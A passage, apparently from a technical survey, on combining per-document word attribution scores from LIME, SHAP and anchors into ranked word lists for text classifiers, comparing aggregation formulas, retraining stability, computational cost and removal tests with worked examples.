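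The formula uses one score per word in each example, so a program needs another rule for words that are repeated within an example. Suppose a word scores +0.6 in a review that uses it once, and −0.1 each time in a review that uses it three times. The mean over the four occurrences is 0.075. Averaging within each review first, then across the two reviews, gives 0.25. Adding up the scores within each review before averaging across reviews gives 0.15.

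An invented example shows how much the choice of average matters. A classifier has labelled several thousand reviews as positive or negative, and a program has scored their words. Each score in this table measures how much a word contributes to the label "positive", and no review contains any of the four words more than once.

| Word | Occurrences | Scores towards "positive" | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
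| not | 100 | 50 at −0.6 ("not good"), 50 at +0.6 ("not bad") | "Not good" reviews negative, "not bad" reviews positive |
| excellent | 40 | All at +0.5 | 30 positive, 10 negative |
| the | 3,000 | 1,500 at +0.01, 1,500 at −0.01 | Each half split evenly |
| lavender | 1 | +0.7 | Positive |

Unlike the absolute mean, the signed mean keeps each score's plus or minus sign. XMD also uses a signed mean, but with the predicted label as the target, so scores change sign in reviews predicted negative. For "not", all 100 scores become +0.6, because the word always counted towards the predicted label. For "excellent", 30 scores stay at +0.5 and 10 become −0.5, so the mean is (15 − 5)/40 = 0.25.

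| Word | Signed mean, target "positive" | Absolute mean | XMD's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| lavender | +0.70 (1st) | 0.70 (1st) | +0.70 (1st) |
| excellent | +0.50 (2nd) | 0.50 (3rd) | +0.25 (3rd) |
| not | 0 (tied for 3rd) | 0.60 (2nd) | +0.60 (2nd) |
| the | 0 (tied for 3rd) | 0.01 (4th) | 0 (4th) |

With a fixed target, the signed mean ranks "not" level with "the", although "not" has a large effect every time it occurs. The absolute mean ranks it above "excellent". If the list covers only reviews predicted positive, however, the signed mean of "not" is +0.6, and the list leaves out the reviews with "not good".

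*$\phi$-Table* (2025) describes the absolute mean as the common way to get a ranking from SHAP values, and objects that such a ranking gives no information about direction, uncertainty or stability. The absolute mean can also make noise look like importance. LIME and SHAP usually estimate their scores from random samples, so a word with no effect may score +0.05 in one document and −0.05 in another. These errors cancel in a signed mean but give an absolute mean of 0.05. The 0.01 for "the" could be entirely due to this kind of error.

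Ghosh reports each word's absolute mean, signed mean and number of occurrences. In the invented example, these three numbers distinguish all four words. For instance, "not" has an absolute mean of 0.60, a signed mean of 0 and 100 occurrences, while "the" has 0.01, 0 and 3,000.

How words are sorted matters when some averages are negative. XMD sorts in descending order, which puts words with strongly negative averages at the bottom. Wong and colleagues use signed means but sort them by absolute value. One of their labels, "regulating scripting", covers students' efforts to manage how they follow the instructions for working together. Of the top 20 words for this label, 18 have negative averages, led by "hypothesis" and "derive" at −0.57. In descending order, the same list would begin with "02" at +0.35 and "ten" at +0.32, neither of which is obviously connected to the label. Sorting by absolute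 value shows that the classifier recognises this label mostly by the absence of words typical of other labels.

"Lavender" comes first in all three rankings because of a single review. Requiring words to occur a minimum number of times would remove it, and using sums or weighted averages would lower its rank.

### Retraining the classifier 100 times

A high average can also be an accident of training. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of some of its weights and the order of the examples, so two copies can be about equally accurate and still rely on different cues. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) compared the attribution scores of retrained networks on a dataset of German credit applications. On average, two copies shared little more than one of their top features. Averaging the scores over a group of 15 networks made them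 much more consistent.

Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, applied a similar idea to word lists. Their data were 38,760 English web texts in eight classes, such as narrative, opinion and how-to. The classifier was XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT. They repeated the following procedure 100 times:

1. Split the texts at random, train the classifier on 67% of them and classify the rest.
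2. Score every token in the remaining texts with integrated gradients towards each predicted class, and normalise the scores within each text by the L2 norm.
3. Give each word the highest score among its pieces.
4. Keep only correct predictions, and only the 20 highest-scoring words in each text.
5. Average the scores of each remaining word for each class.

A word counted as a stable keyword for a class if it was selected in more than 60% of the 100 runs. Words that occurred in five or fewer texts were also dropped.

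Because only the top 20 words in each text are kept, a word's keyword score is its average over the texts where it reaches the top 20, rather than over all the texts where it occurs. Suppose a word occurs in 100 texts and scores 0.4 in five of them and close to 0 in the rest. Its average over all 100 texts would be about 0.02, but if it reaches the top 20 only in those five, its keyword score is 0.4. The selection also favours positive scores, so the lists contain few words that count against a class.

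The next table gives the results. The F1 score combines the share of a class's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. A perfect score is 100%.

| Class | Mean F1 | Texts per run, on average | Top stable keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrical | 83% | 172 | lyrics, music, poem |
| Narrative | 79% | 5,775 | newswire, reddit, afp |
| Interactive discussion | 76% | 876 | question, faq, forum |
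| Informational description | 63% | 3,399 | abstract, geoscience, faqs |
| How-to | 55% | 521 | how, recipe, recipes |
| Opinion | 54% | 2,854 | psalms, weblog, review |
| Informational persuasion | 41% | 531 | description, pdf, publishers |
| Spoken | 26% | 206 | None |

Most of the keywords fit their class, and on average 82 of a class's top 100 didn't appear in the top 100 of any other class. The Spoken class had no stable keywords, probably because the classifier's performance on it was so unstable. Its F1 score had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, slightly more than its mean, which suggests that the classifier recognised hardly any Spoken texts in many of the runs. A run without correct predictions for a class can't select any keywords for it. Rönnqvist and colleagues attribute the unstable performance partly to the class's small size, but the Lyrical class was even smaller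 and had many stable keywords.

The 60% threshold also keeps rare words such as "lavender" from becoming stable keywords, whatever their scores. A word that occurs in only one text can be selected only when that text is among the 33% held out for scoring, which happens in about 33 of 100 runs. If a word occurs in two texts, at least one of them is held out in about 55 of 100 runs, since $1-0.67^2\approx0.55$.

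In *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (2022), the later published version, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues repeated the 100 runs with a threshold of 70%, and Spoken again had no stable keyword. Before filtering, the top ten words for informational description included "lollies", "verdant" and "gerald". The ten had average scores between 0.79 and 0.93, but nine were selected in only one run and the other in three. The best stable keyword was "abstract", which was selected in 98% of the runs but ranked 45th in the unfiltered list, with an average score of 0.56. To collect 100 stable keywords for a class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

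They also trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the same splits. It has one weight per word and class, so its top words can be read directly from the weights. On average, its 100 best keywords were selected in 92% of the runs, compared with 74% for XLM-R. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the words selected for the SVM in each run were the 1,000 with the highest weights for each class, while XLM-R's words had to reach the top 20 in at least one correctly classified text.

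Rönnqvist and colleagues explain the instability as noise in the attribution scores, but their experiment can't rule out that the retrained classifiers really did rely on different words. If a classifier already in use relies on a word that most other copies ignore, the filter removes that word, even though someone reviewing that classifier needs to see it. Stable keywords describe what a type of classifier tends to learn from a dataset, so the reviewer also needs the unfiltered scores of the copy in use. Ghosh and Wong and colleagues instead explain individual trained classifiers, so their lists don't show which words would still rank high after retraining.

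A stable keyword can also be a shortcut. In the 2022 lists, "monday", "tuesday", "wednesday" and "thursday" are among the top 15 keywords for opinion, and each was selected in at least 97% of the runs, but weekday names are a poor reason to call a text an opinion piece. Retraining can't reveal such shortcuts because all 100 training sets came from the same collection.

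## Formulas that correct for common and rare words

In the invented example, adding up each word's scores instead of averaging them would move "lavender" down the list, but would also move "the" up. The 3,000 occurrences of "the", each with an absolute score of 0.01, add up to 30, while the 40 occurrences of "excellent" at 0.5 add up to 20. A sum favours common words because they collect small errors from thousands of documents, while an average favours rare words because they need only one high score. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) point out in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that neither gives a good explanation of the classifier, and researchers have proposed several formulas that lie between the two.

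### Sums, averages and entropy

Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, write the sum and the average as one formula. For a word $w$ with $n_w$ occurrences, it is

$$g_w=C(w)\sum_{o=1}^{n_w}|\phi_w(o)|$$

where $\phi_w(o)$ is the word's score in occurrence $o$. Setting $C(w)$ to 1 gives the sum, and setting it to $1/n_w$ gives the absolute mean, which they used in their experiments. Weights in between are also possible. With $1/\sqrt{n_w}$, the invented example ranks "not" first at 6.0, followed by "excellent" at 3.2, "lavender" at 0.7 and "the" at 0.5. This order looks sensible, but there is no particular reason to prefer the square root to any other power.

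LIME's submodular pick gives each word the square root of its summed scores as an importance weight:

$$I_j^{\text{root}}=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is again the score of word $j$ in document $i$. This formula ranks words in the same order as the plain sum. The square root matters only because submodular pick adds up the weights of different words. The root reduces the weight of "not" from 86 times that of "lavender" to about nine times.

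Van der Linden and colleagues spell out what the root-sum assumes: words with higher scores affect the predictions more, and so do words that occur more often. They doubt the assumption about frequency for text, where "the" and "is" occur in almost every document. Their average importance therefore divides the sum by the number of documents in which the word has a score:

$$I_j^{\text{avg}}=\frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{\bigl|\{i: W_{ij}\neq 0\}\bigr|}$$

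This is the absolute mean, except that it leaves out documents in which LIME's cap on the number of words excluded the word.

A word's average importance can be misleading when its effect varies between texts, as it often does when there are many labels. Suppose "orbit" scores 0.5 in each of 50 posts about space and 0.01 in each of 150 posts about other topics. Its average is only 0.13, which hides its large effect in the posts about space.

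Their homogeneity-weighted importance goes back to the root-sum and lowers it for words whose scores are spread over several labels. It assumes that a word is informative to the extent that its influence belongs to one label. The calculation first takes the root-sum separately for each label $c$, using only the set $S_c$ of documents to which the classifier gave that label, and turns the results into shares:

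$$p_{cj}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_c}|W_{ij}|}}{\sum_{c'}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_{c'}}|W_{ij}|}}$$

The Shannon entropy of these shares, $H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$, measures the spread. It is 0 if all the scores come from documents with one label, and it is highest if the shares are equal. The final formula is

$$I_j^{H}=\left(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)I_j^{\text{root}}$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropy of any word. A word that occurs only once always has an entropy of 0, so only its small root-sum can keep it down the list.

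| Word | Root-sum | Average importance | Homogeneity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 7.75 (1st) | 0.60 (2nd) | 0 (tied for 3rd) |
| the | 5.48 (2nd) | 0.01 (4th) | 0 (tied for 3rd) |
| excellent | 4.47 (3rd) | 0.50 (3rd) | 0.23 (2nd) |
| lavender | 0.84 (4th) | 0.70 (1st) | 0.84 (1st) |

Homogeneity weighting removes "the", as intended, but it also removes "not" and almost removes "excellent", which pushed towards "positive" in all 40 reviews. This happens because the formula ignores the sign of each score and counts the score towards the label the classifier gave the review. The classifier labelled 10 reviews negative because of other words, so the +0.5 for "excellent" in those reviews counts as importance for "negative". The root-sums for "excellent" are 3.87 for "positive" and 2.24 for "negative", or shares of 63% and 37%. The entropy of these shares is 0.95 bits, close to the two-label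 maximum of 1 bit, so "excellent" keeps only 5% of its root-sum.

The square root makes this worse. Without it, the shares would be 75% and 25%, and "excellent" would keep 19% of its root-sum, or 0.84, the same as "lavender". Grouping the scores by their sign instead of by the document's label would leave "excellent" at its full 4.47.

The weighting is less harsh when there are many labels. With 20 labels, a word spread evenly across all of them has the maximum entropy, 4.32 bits. If the dataset contains such a word, a word split equally between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit and keeps 77% of its root-sum. With only two labels, it would keep nothing. This fits the tests by van der Linden and colleagues, in which homogeneity weighting did better than the average on 20 newsgroup topics but slightly worse on two sentiment labels.

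None of these formulas corrects for differences in scale between documents, although van der Linden and colleagues point them out. *NormLime* (2019) addresses this by weighting each score by the word's share of its explanation before averaging. A score of 0.3 that makes up 60% of an explanation contributes 0.18, while the same score contributes 0.03 if it makes up 10%.

### Separating anchor words from background words

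Mor and colleagues aggregate anchors instead of numerical scores. For each label, they take the documents to which the classifier gave that label and count how many occurrences of word $w$ are anchors, $A^+(w)$, and how many are not, $A^-(w)$. The root-sum then becomes $\sqrt{A^+(w)}$, and average importance becomes the share of occurrences that are anchors. Homogeneity weighting changes little here because most words are anchors for at most one label and so have very low entropy.

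Their own formula comes from a simple model of how the words got into the documents. It treats the positions of the anchors as given and fills every position independently:

- At a position that isn't an anchor, the model draws a word from a background distribution $p$.
- At an anchor position, it draws from an anchor distribution $q$ with probability $\alpha$. With probability $1-\alpha$ the anchor is a mistake, and the word comes from $p$ as well.

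The aim is to find the $p$ and $q$ that make the real documents most probable. The logarithm of that probability is

$$\sum_w A^+(w)\log\bigl(\alpha q(w)+(1-\alpha)p(w)\bigr)+\sum_w A^-(w)\log p(w)$$

Let $m(w)=\alpha q(w)+(1-\alpha)p(w)$, the probability of finding $w$ at an anchor position. The first sum then depends only on $m$ and the second only on $p$. Each is largest when the distribution equals the observed shares, so $m(w)=A^+(w)/N^+$ and $p(w)=A^-(w)/N^-$, where $N^+$ and $N^-$ are the total numbers of anchors and non-anchors. Solving for $q$ gives

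$$\tilde q(w)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{N^+}-\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A^-(w)}{N^-}$$

Mor and colleagues get the same result with Lagrange multipliers. They rank words by $\tilde q$, a word's share of all anchors minus a correction for how common the word is elsewhere.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 anchors and 100,000 non-anchors for the label "positive", and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the value in the paper's experiments. If "excellent" occurs 30 times as an anchor and 10 times as a non-anchor, the formula gives $2\times0.03-0.0001=0.0599$.

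| Word | Anchor occurrences | Other occurrences | Root-sum | Average | Two-distribution formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 30 | 10 | 5.48 (1st) | 0.75 (2nd) | 0.0599 (1st) |
| the | 20 | 6,000 | 4.47 (2nd) | 0.003 (3rd) | −0.0200 (3rd) |
| lavender | 1 | 0 | 1.00 (3rd) | 1.00 (1st) | 0.0020 (2nd) |

"The" makes up 2% of the anchors but 6% of the other words, as one would expect if its anchors were mistakes. "Lavender" can't move far up the ranking because it makes up only 0.1% of the anchors.

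A probability can't be negative, so −0.02 isn't a valid value for $q$. Mor and colleagues fix this by adding the size of the lowest value, here 0.02, to every word's value and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This doesn't change how the words rank.

The order depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ the model allows no mistaken anchors, the correction disappears, and the ranking is the same as for the root-sum. In the example, "the" ranks above "lavender" once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.68.

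Common words can still rank high when $\alpha$ is 0.5. If "movie" occurred 50 times as an anchor and 2,000 times otherwise, it would score 0.08 and beat "excellent", although "movie" would be an anchor in only 2.4% of its occurrences and "excellent" is one in 75%. The formula gives high scores to words that account for many anchors, as long as they don't make up too large a share of the background.

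### Word lists from real classifiers

Mor and colleagues compared the formulas on classifiers for tweets and on classifiers that separate spam from genuine Amazon reviews. They used only texts of up to 200 characters because longer ones had fewer anchors. The table shows the first seven words of some of the lists.

| Formula | Toys, label "not spam" | Home and kitchen, label "spam" |
|---|---|---|
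| Root-sum | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to, this | great, love, best, good, and, my, I |
| Average | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone, files | castle, boys, visited, wars, kumar, vibrant, lavender |
| Two-distribution | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it, would | great, love, best, excellent, perfect, loves, wonderful |

The lists from the average are useless to a reviewer. The lists from the other two formulas show that the classifiers associate praise with spam and complaints with genuine reviews. The two-distribution formula removes "the", "to" and "this" from the top of the list for toys, though "but", "it" and "would" remain.

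The difference is clearest further down the list for positive tweets about the coronavirus. The top eight words, including "hand", "help" and "safe", are the same under both formulas. But "corona" ranks 15th by root-sum and 753rd by the two-distribution formula. "Co", probably left over from shortened web links, falls from 11th to 752nd. Both words are common in tweets on this topic, whether the tweets are positive or not.

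### Stop words and minimum counts

Simpler fixes are to delete stop words and to require a minimum number of occurrences. Mor and colleagues do both, with a minimum of five. They report that this saves a lot of computation and hardly affects the quality of the list.

However, deleting stop words can remove words that matter to the classifier. "Not" comes first in the list for genuine toy reviews, but the version without stop words begins with "small", "broke" and "disappointed". Someone who sees only that version can't tell that the classifier reacts to negation. In the ExSum experiments, many stop words also had noticeable effects. Computing scores for stop words and hiding them from the list is therefore safer than skipping them, although it takes more computation.

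Even a minimum count as low as five can greatly reduce the number of irrelevant words with high averages. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant words occur once each, and the method wrongly marks 10% of all occurrences as anchors. About 1,000 of these words would then have an average of 1, the highest possible. If each word occurred five times, the method would have to mark all five occurrences wrongly to produce an average of 1, and the expected number of such words would be only 0.1. About 86 words would still have an average of 0.6 or more, so a low threshold doesn't remove the problem entirely.

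Minimum counts are still in use. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, averaged integrated-gradients scores for classifiers that detect dementia from speech transcripts. They included only words that occurred at least 10 times and in at least five transcripts on average, and a looser threshold of five occurrences and three transcripts led to similar conclusions. The transcript minimum excludes words that are frequent only because one speaker repeats them.

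With only 48 test transcripts, though, a word has to appear in about a tenth of them to qualify. The threshold also doesn't remove common artefacts. Many of the highest-scoring words came from the task the speakers had been given or from the way the transcripts were written. And a minimum count hides shortcuts that are rare in the dataset, even if they would be common in the texts the classifier is later used on.

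### The cost of scoring every word

Testing whether a single word is an anchor takes many runs of the classifier, each on a copy of the document in which a language model has replaced other words. A task-level explanation requires this test for every token in every document. Mor and colleagues needed almost two days to run the published program on 10,000 documents, or about 17 seconds per document. Better code reduced this to just over an hour, which is still too slow for exploring a classifier interactively.

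The computation can be reduced further because the user wants only the top words, 20 in these experiments, and doesn't need exact scores for the rest. An anytime algorithm, which has a usable answer whenever the user stops it, goes through the documents one by one, starting with those on which the classifier is most confident. After each document, it updates the counts of anchors and non-anchors, recalculates the scores from the documents seen so far, and adjusts the list. Other document orders worked about as well.

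The algorithm also stops testing words that can no longer make the list. For each word, it calculates the score the word would have if all its remaining occurrences were anchors, and drops the word if that score is lower than the score of the last word on the list. Suppose the list ranks words by number of anchors and the 20th and last word has 12. A word with 3 anchors so far and 8 occurrences left to test can reach 11 at most, so the algorithm can drop it.

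This filter reduces the running time by 30–40%. It can't cause mistakes with the root-sum, because the number of anchors never falls and the score needed for 20th place can only rise. With the average or the two-distribution formula, a listed word's score can drop later, so the filter could discard a word that would have made the final list.

The largest savings come from making each anchor test less careful. An error that would spoil the explanation of one document matters less among thousands. Mor and colleagues changed three settings:

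- **Replacement words.** The language model normally chooses from its 500 most likely suggestions for each word it replaces. Reducing this to 50 saved time and sometimes even improved the list.
- **Certainty.** The program normally keeps sampling until the probability of wrongly accepting an anchor is at most 10%. Allowing a higher error rate requires fewer samples, and in nearly all tests the list got better as well as faster.
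- **Required precision.** A word that has often been an anchor faces a lower threshold in later documents, down to a minimum of 0.55. This setting reduced quality the most. One likely reason is that a word with a lucky start finds it easier to collect more anchors.

Together with the filters for stop words and rare words, these changes made the computation up to 30 times faster. The faster lists generally shared about 80% of their words (16 of 20) with the lists from the full computation, and usually did only slightly worse in removal tests.

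### Cheaper scores for each document

Recent work mostly tries to reduce the computation needed for individual explanations, and therefore for combining them. SHAP is the obvious method to speed up. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives its average time as 3.47 seconds per document for a BERT classifier on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, which is more than 150 times as long as a single run of the classifier. The scores became stable only with more than 2,000 altered copies per document, and longer texts needed more.

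Researchers often estimate word attributions from few samples. *DocXEval* (2026), which compared 13 explanation methods on tasks such as classifying scanned documents, used 200 samples for LIME and KernelSHAP to balance quality and computation. Fewer samples mean larger random errors, which inflate a word's importance when its attributions are averaged as absolute values.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* trains a second model to predict the Shapley values directly from the text. This model takes less than 50 milliseconds per document, which cuts the time for 10,000 documents from 9.6 hours to about 8 minutes, not counting training.

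*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) uses a similar idea with a much smaller network. For each word, the network transforms BERT's vector for the word and BERT's summary vector for the whole text. The word's predicted score is the cosine similarity of the two results, a number between −1 and 1. The training data are LIME or SHAP scores for 400 sentences per label.

Explaining a short sentence then takes 0.52 seconds, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME or SHAP with 256 altered copies. Preparing the LIME scores takes about an hour and training takes about six, so the method saves time overall only after roughly 5,000 short sentences. A reviewer who reads single explanations would not need that many, but a word list based on a whole dataset could.

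The predictions differ noticeably from the scores they approximate. On a classifier of emotions, PLEX and LIME agreed on the most important word in nearly 80% of sentences, but their top three words overlapped by only about half. On a classifier of depression, the sign of PLEX's score matched SHAP's for just over 75% of all words and for 98% of words with an absolute score of at least 0.05. Averaging over many documents will even out random differences but won't correct a systematic error, such as the network always scoring a certain word too high. Rahulamathavan and colleagues didn't test aggregated lists.

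Finding anchors also takes less computation now. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) stores a rough rule for each document it explains, which keeps the prediction the same in at least 80% of altered copies. For a new document, it looks up the most similar stored document and replaces each word in that document's rule with the closest word in the new text. It then adds words until the rule reaches the usual 95%. If no stored document is similar enough, it builds the rule from scratch.

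| Classifier and task | Original, seconds per text | With stored rules | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, film-review sentiment | 32 | 19 | 1.7 times |
| Gemma 2 2B, film-review sentiment | 270 | 59 | 4.6 times |
| Gemma 2 2B, news topics | 259 | 89 | 2.9 times |
| Llama 3 8B, film-review sentiment | 513 | 59 | 8.7 times |

Gemma is a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, and Llama is a Meta language model with about 8 billion. Even at the faster rate, explaining 10,000 texts one after another with Llama would take almost a week instead of 59 days. As Yu and colleagues note, the reductions in computation that Mor and colleagues achieve don't help with a single explanation, because these reductions come partly from skipping documents and words.

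Rules of this kind usually contain several words, so they don't fit directly into the formulas for single words. For Llama, the average rule had 4.3 words with the original program and 5.4 with stored rules. Someone who wants a ranked list of words has to decide how to divide each rule's credit among its words. Reusing rules also means that similar documents no longer get independent explanations, so one poor rule could influence the list several times.

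### Exact answers for one document and for a dataset

All these programs estimate their scores, and theoretical work explains why. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) examines how hard it is to calculate exact Shapley values, both for one input and as a signed average over all inputs. For linear regression and decision trees, both can be calculated in polynomial time, so the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This holds for the common versions of SHAP that replace missing features with a fixed baseline or with random values from the data.

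For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues proved that even the version with a fixed baseline is hard, both for one input and for the average. No algorithm can calculate these values quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Averaging therefore doesn't make exact Shapley values easier to calculate, but it usually doesn't make them much harder either, since the average could often be calculated quickly where the individual values could.

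Explanations that resemble anchors can be easier to find for a whole dataset than for a single document. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) looked for small sets of features that determine the prediction with at least a given probability. The local version is the probability that a random input gets the same label as one document, given that the two agree on the chosen features. The global version averages this probability over all documents.

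Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad" or neither, and each word independently appears in 10% of reviews. For a review with "not bad", fixing both words guarantees the label "positive". Fixing only one gives that label in 10% of random reviews, but fixing nothing gives it in 82%. If the required probability is 80%, a search that starts with both words and removes one at a time stops immediately, because removing either word lowers the probability to 10%. It therefore misses the empty set, which meets the requirement.

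The global probability can't drop in this way. In the same example, it is 70% with no words fixed, 82% with one and 100% with both. Fixing another word divides the reviews into smaller groups, and on average the labels within those groups can't become less uniform. A search that removes one feature at a time therefore always ends with a set from which no more features can be removed. Bassan and colleagues proved that this search takes polynomial time on a fixed dataset for any classifier that runs in polynomial time. The same task for a single document is NP-hard for neural networks.

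The result depends on using a fixed dataset. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that when there are many features, a dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so a set of features that explains the classifier's predictions on the dataset may not explain its predictions on other inputs. Their algorithm queries the classifier on new inputs and, with high probability, finds a set of at most $k$ features that is within $\epsilon$ of the best one.

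It assumes that the features are independent of each other, but words in a text aren't. The upper bound on its running time also rises steeply with the number of words, $k$. If each feature records whether a word is present, the bound is polynomial in $(2k/\epsilon)^k$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, this expression equals 216,000 for three words and ten billion for five.

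## Tests of whether a ranked list reflects the classifier

A ranked list can look sensible and still misrepresent the classifier, because readers judge it by their own idea of which words should matter. Removal tests are more objective. They delete highly ranked words and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. Van der Linden et al. and Mor et al. both used removal tests to compare aggregation formulas, but they deleted the words differently and got opposite results for averages.

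### Two ways of deleting the top words

The per-document test, used by van der Linden and colleagues, deletes the highest-ranked words that each document contains. If "lavender" comes first in the ranking but a review doesn't contain it, the program moves down the ranking until it reaches a word that the review does contain. Let $d^{(k)}$ be document $d$ without its $k$ highest-ranked words, and let $f_{p_d}$ be the probability of the label that the classifier predicted for the full document. The score for up to $K$ deletions is

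$$R_{\text{doc}}(K)=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\operatorname{avg}_{d}\bigl[f_{p_d}(d)-f_{p_d}(d^{(k)})\bigr]$$

Suppose the probability for one review is 0.9 before any deletion, 0.6 after one and 0.5 after two. The falls from the original probability are 0, 0.3 and 0.4, so the score for $K=2$ is 0.7/3, or about 0.23. The effect of the first deletion also counts in every later term, so a ranking scores higher if the most influential words come first.

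The fixed-list test, used by Mor and colleagues, deletes the same words $w_1,\dots,w_k$ from every document in $D_c$, the set of documents that the classifier labelled $c$. Documents that contain none of these words stay as they are:

$$R_{\text{list}}(K,c)=\frac{1}{K+1}\operatorname{avg}_{d\in D_c}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f_c(d)-f_c(d\setminus\{w_1,\dots,w_k\})\bigr]$$

This is closer to what a reviewer needs, since a reviewer reads only the top of the list (20 words in these experiments). The per-document test also depends on words much further down the list, because most documents contain few or none of the top 20.

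### Opposite results for average importance

Van der Linden and colleagues used LIME scores for two classifiers. An LSTM labelled sentences from film, product and business reviews as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. A convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words, sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with about 75% accuracy. To test the rankings, they deleted up to 20 words per sentence and up to 50 per post. For both classifiers, ranking words by average importance scored well above ranking them by LIME's root-sum, which was only slightly better than deleting random words. Deleting the first few words in the root-sum ranking had no more effect than deleting random ones.

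Mor and colleagues used anchors and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on their tweets and Amazon reviews. Average importance did worse than the other formulas. The two-distribution formula produced the steepest initial fall in confidence, and the root-sum came close to it overall. The results for BERT and logistic regression were similar.

A third comparison agrees with the first. In *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to predict from a coronavirus paper's abstract whether the paper would be cited more often than the median. They used van der Linden and colleagues' measure with up to ten deletions and calculated the area under the resulting curve. The area was 0.48 for LIME's average importance, 0.33 for the absolute mean of SHAP scores, 0.26 for LIME's root-sum and about 0 for random deletion.

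This classifier averages the vectors of all the words in an abstract and applies logistic regression, so its raw score for the abstract is the average of fixed scores for the words. Ranking words by these fixed scores gives an exact ranking, which had an area of 0.50, only slightly more than the ranking by average importance. But averaging importance suits this classifier unusually well, because a word's score never depends on the words around it.

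The conflict probably arises because a fixed list of rare words changes very few documents. In the invented example of "not", "the", "excellent" and "lavender", suppose the classifier predicts "positive" for half of 3,000 reviews. Every review contains "the" and at most one of the other three words, and deleting a word lowers the probability of "positive" by the word's score. The table shows the average fall in this probability among the reviews predicted positive after one deletion, ignoring all other words.

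| | Ranked by average importance | Ranked by root-sum |
|---|---|---|
| First word on the list | lavender | not |
| Per-document test | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Fixed-list test | 0.0005 | 0.020 |

In the per-document test, the program deletes "not" from the 50 positive reviews that contain it under both rankings. The results differ on the 30 positive reviews that contain "excellent". Root-sum ranks "the" above "excellent", so the program deletes "the" and the probability barely changes. Average importance ranks "excellent" higher, and deleting it lowers the probability by 0.5. In the fixed-list test, the program deletes "lavender" under average importance, which changes one review out of 1,500.

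With only four words, average importance would catch up at the second deletion, which removes "not". But real datasets contain enough rare words to fill the list. Deleting 20 words like "lavender", each found in a different review, would lower the average probability by less than 0.01 in total.

This explanation is an inference, since neither team ran both tests on the same lists. The attribution methods also differ, which may explain part of the conflict. The root-sum adds up the many small scores that LIME can give a common word. Under the anchor method, a word that rarely decides the prediction is mostly a non-anchor and adds nothing to the sum. The root-sum may therefore have been computed from less noisy scores in Mor and colleagues' experiments.

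A high score on the fixed-list test doesn't guarantee a useful list. Mor and colleagues prefer the lists from their own formula because they contain fewer words like "the" and "to", but they acknowledge that the test doesn't measure this advantage. Deleting "the" hardly changes a prediction, so including it does little to a list's score beyond taking up one of the 20 places. Rare shortcuts also contribute little to the score. If a shortcut occurs in 1% of the documents, deleting it can lower the average probability by at most 0.01, even if the classifier depends on it completely in those documents.

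*EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) applied Mor and colleagues' aggregation to a detector of machine-written messages, with a separate list for each kind of utterance. In every setting tested, these lists got higher removal scores than a single list for the whole dataset.

### Other reasons for a rise or fall in confidence

Deleting words often leaves ungrammatical text, which the sentiment classifier in the ExSum experiments rated as more negative. Deleting stop words from positive reviews lowers such a classifier's confidence even if the meaning of those words plays no part in the prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a deletion test as valid only if the model's training included inputs altered in the same way. Ordinary classifiers rarely meet this condition.

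Comparing a ranking with random deletion controls for only some of the damage that deletion does to a sentence, because one ranking may remove mostly adjectives and another mostly function words. The start of the curve is more informative than the end, because a 20-word sentence has no words left after 20 deletions under any ranking.

A ranking by absolute scores can also do badly on a removal test because it correctly includes words that count against the predicted label. If the classifier labels a review negative despite the word "excellent", deleting "excellent" makes the classifier more confident and lowers the removal score.

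Deleting a word that the classifier uses may not change the prediction if the text contains other words with the same effect. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive if it contains at least one of "great", "excellent" and "superb", and 0.1 otherwise. For a review with all three words, the probability falls only after all three are deleted, so the best possible score for $K=3$ is (0 + 0 + 0.8)/4 = 0.2. If the classifier relied on "great" alone, a perfect ranking would score (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.6.

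Removal scores from different classifiers are not directly comparable. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on how a model works, and proposes rescaling each score to the range possible for that model. Rescaling requires much more computation, but it isn't needed to compare several rankings for the same classifier.

### Inserting, masking and appending words

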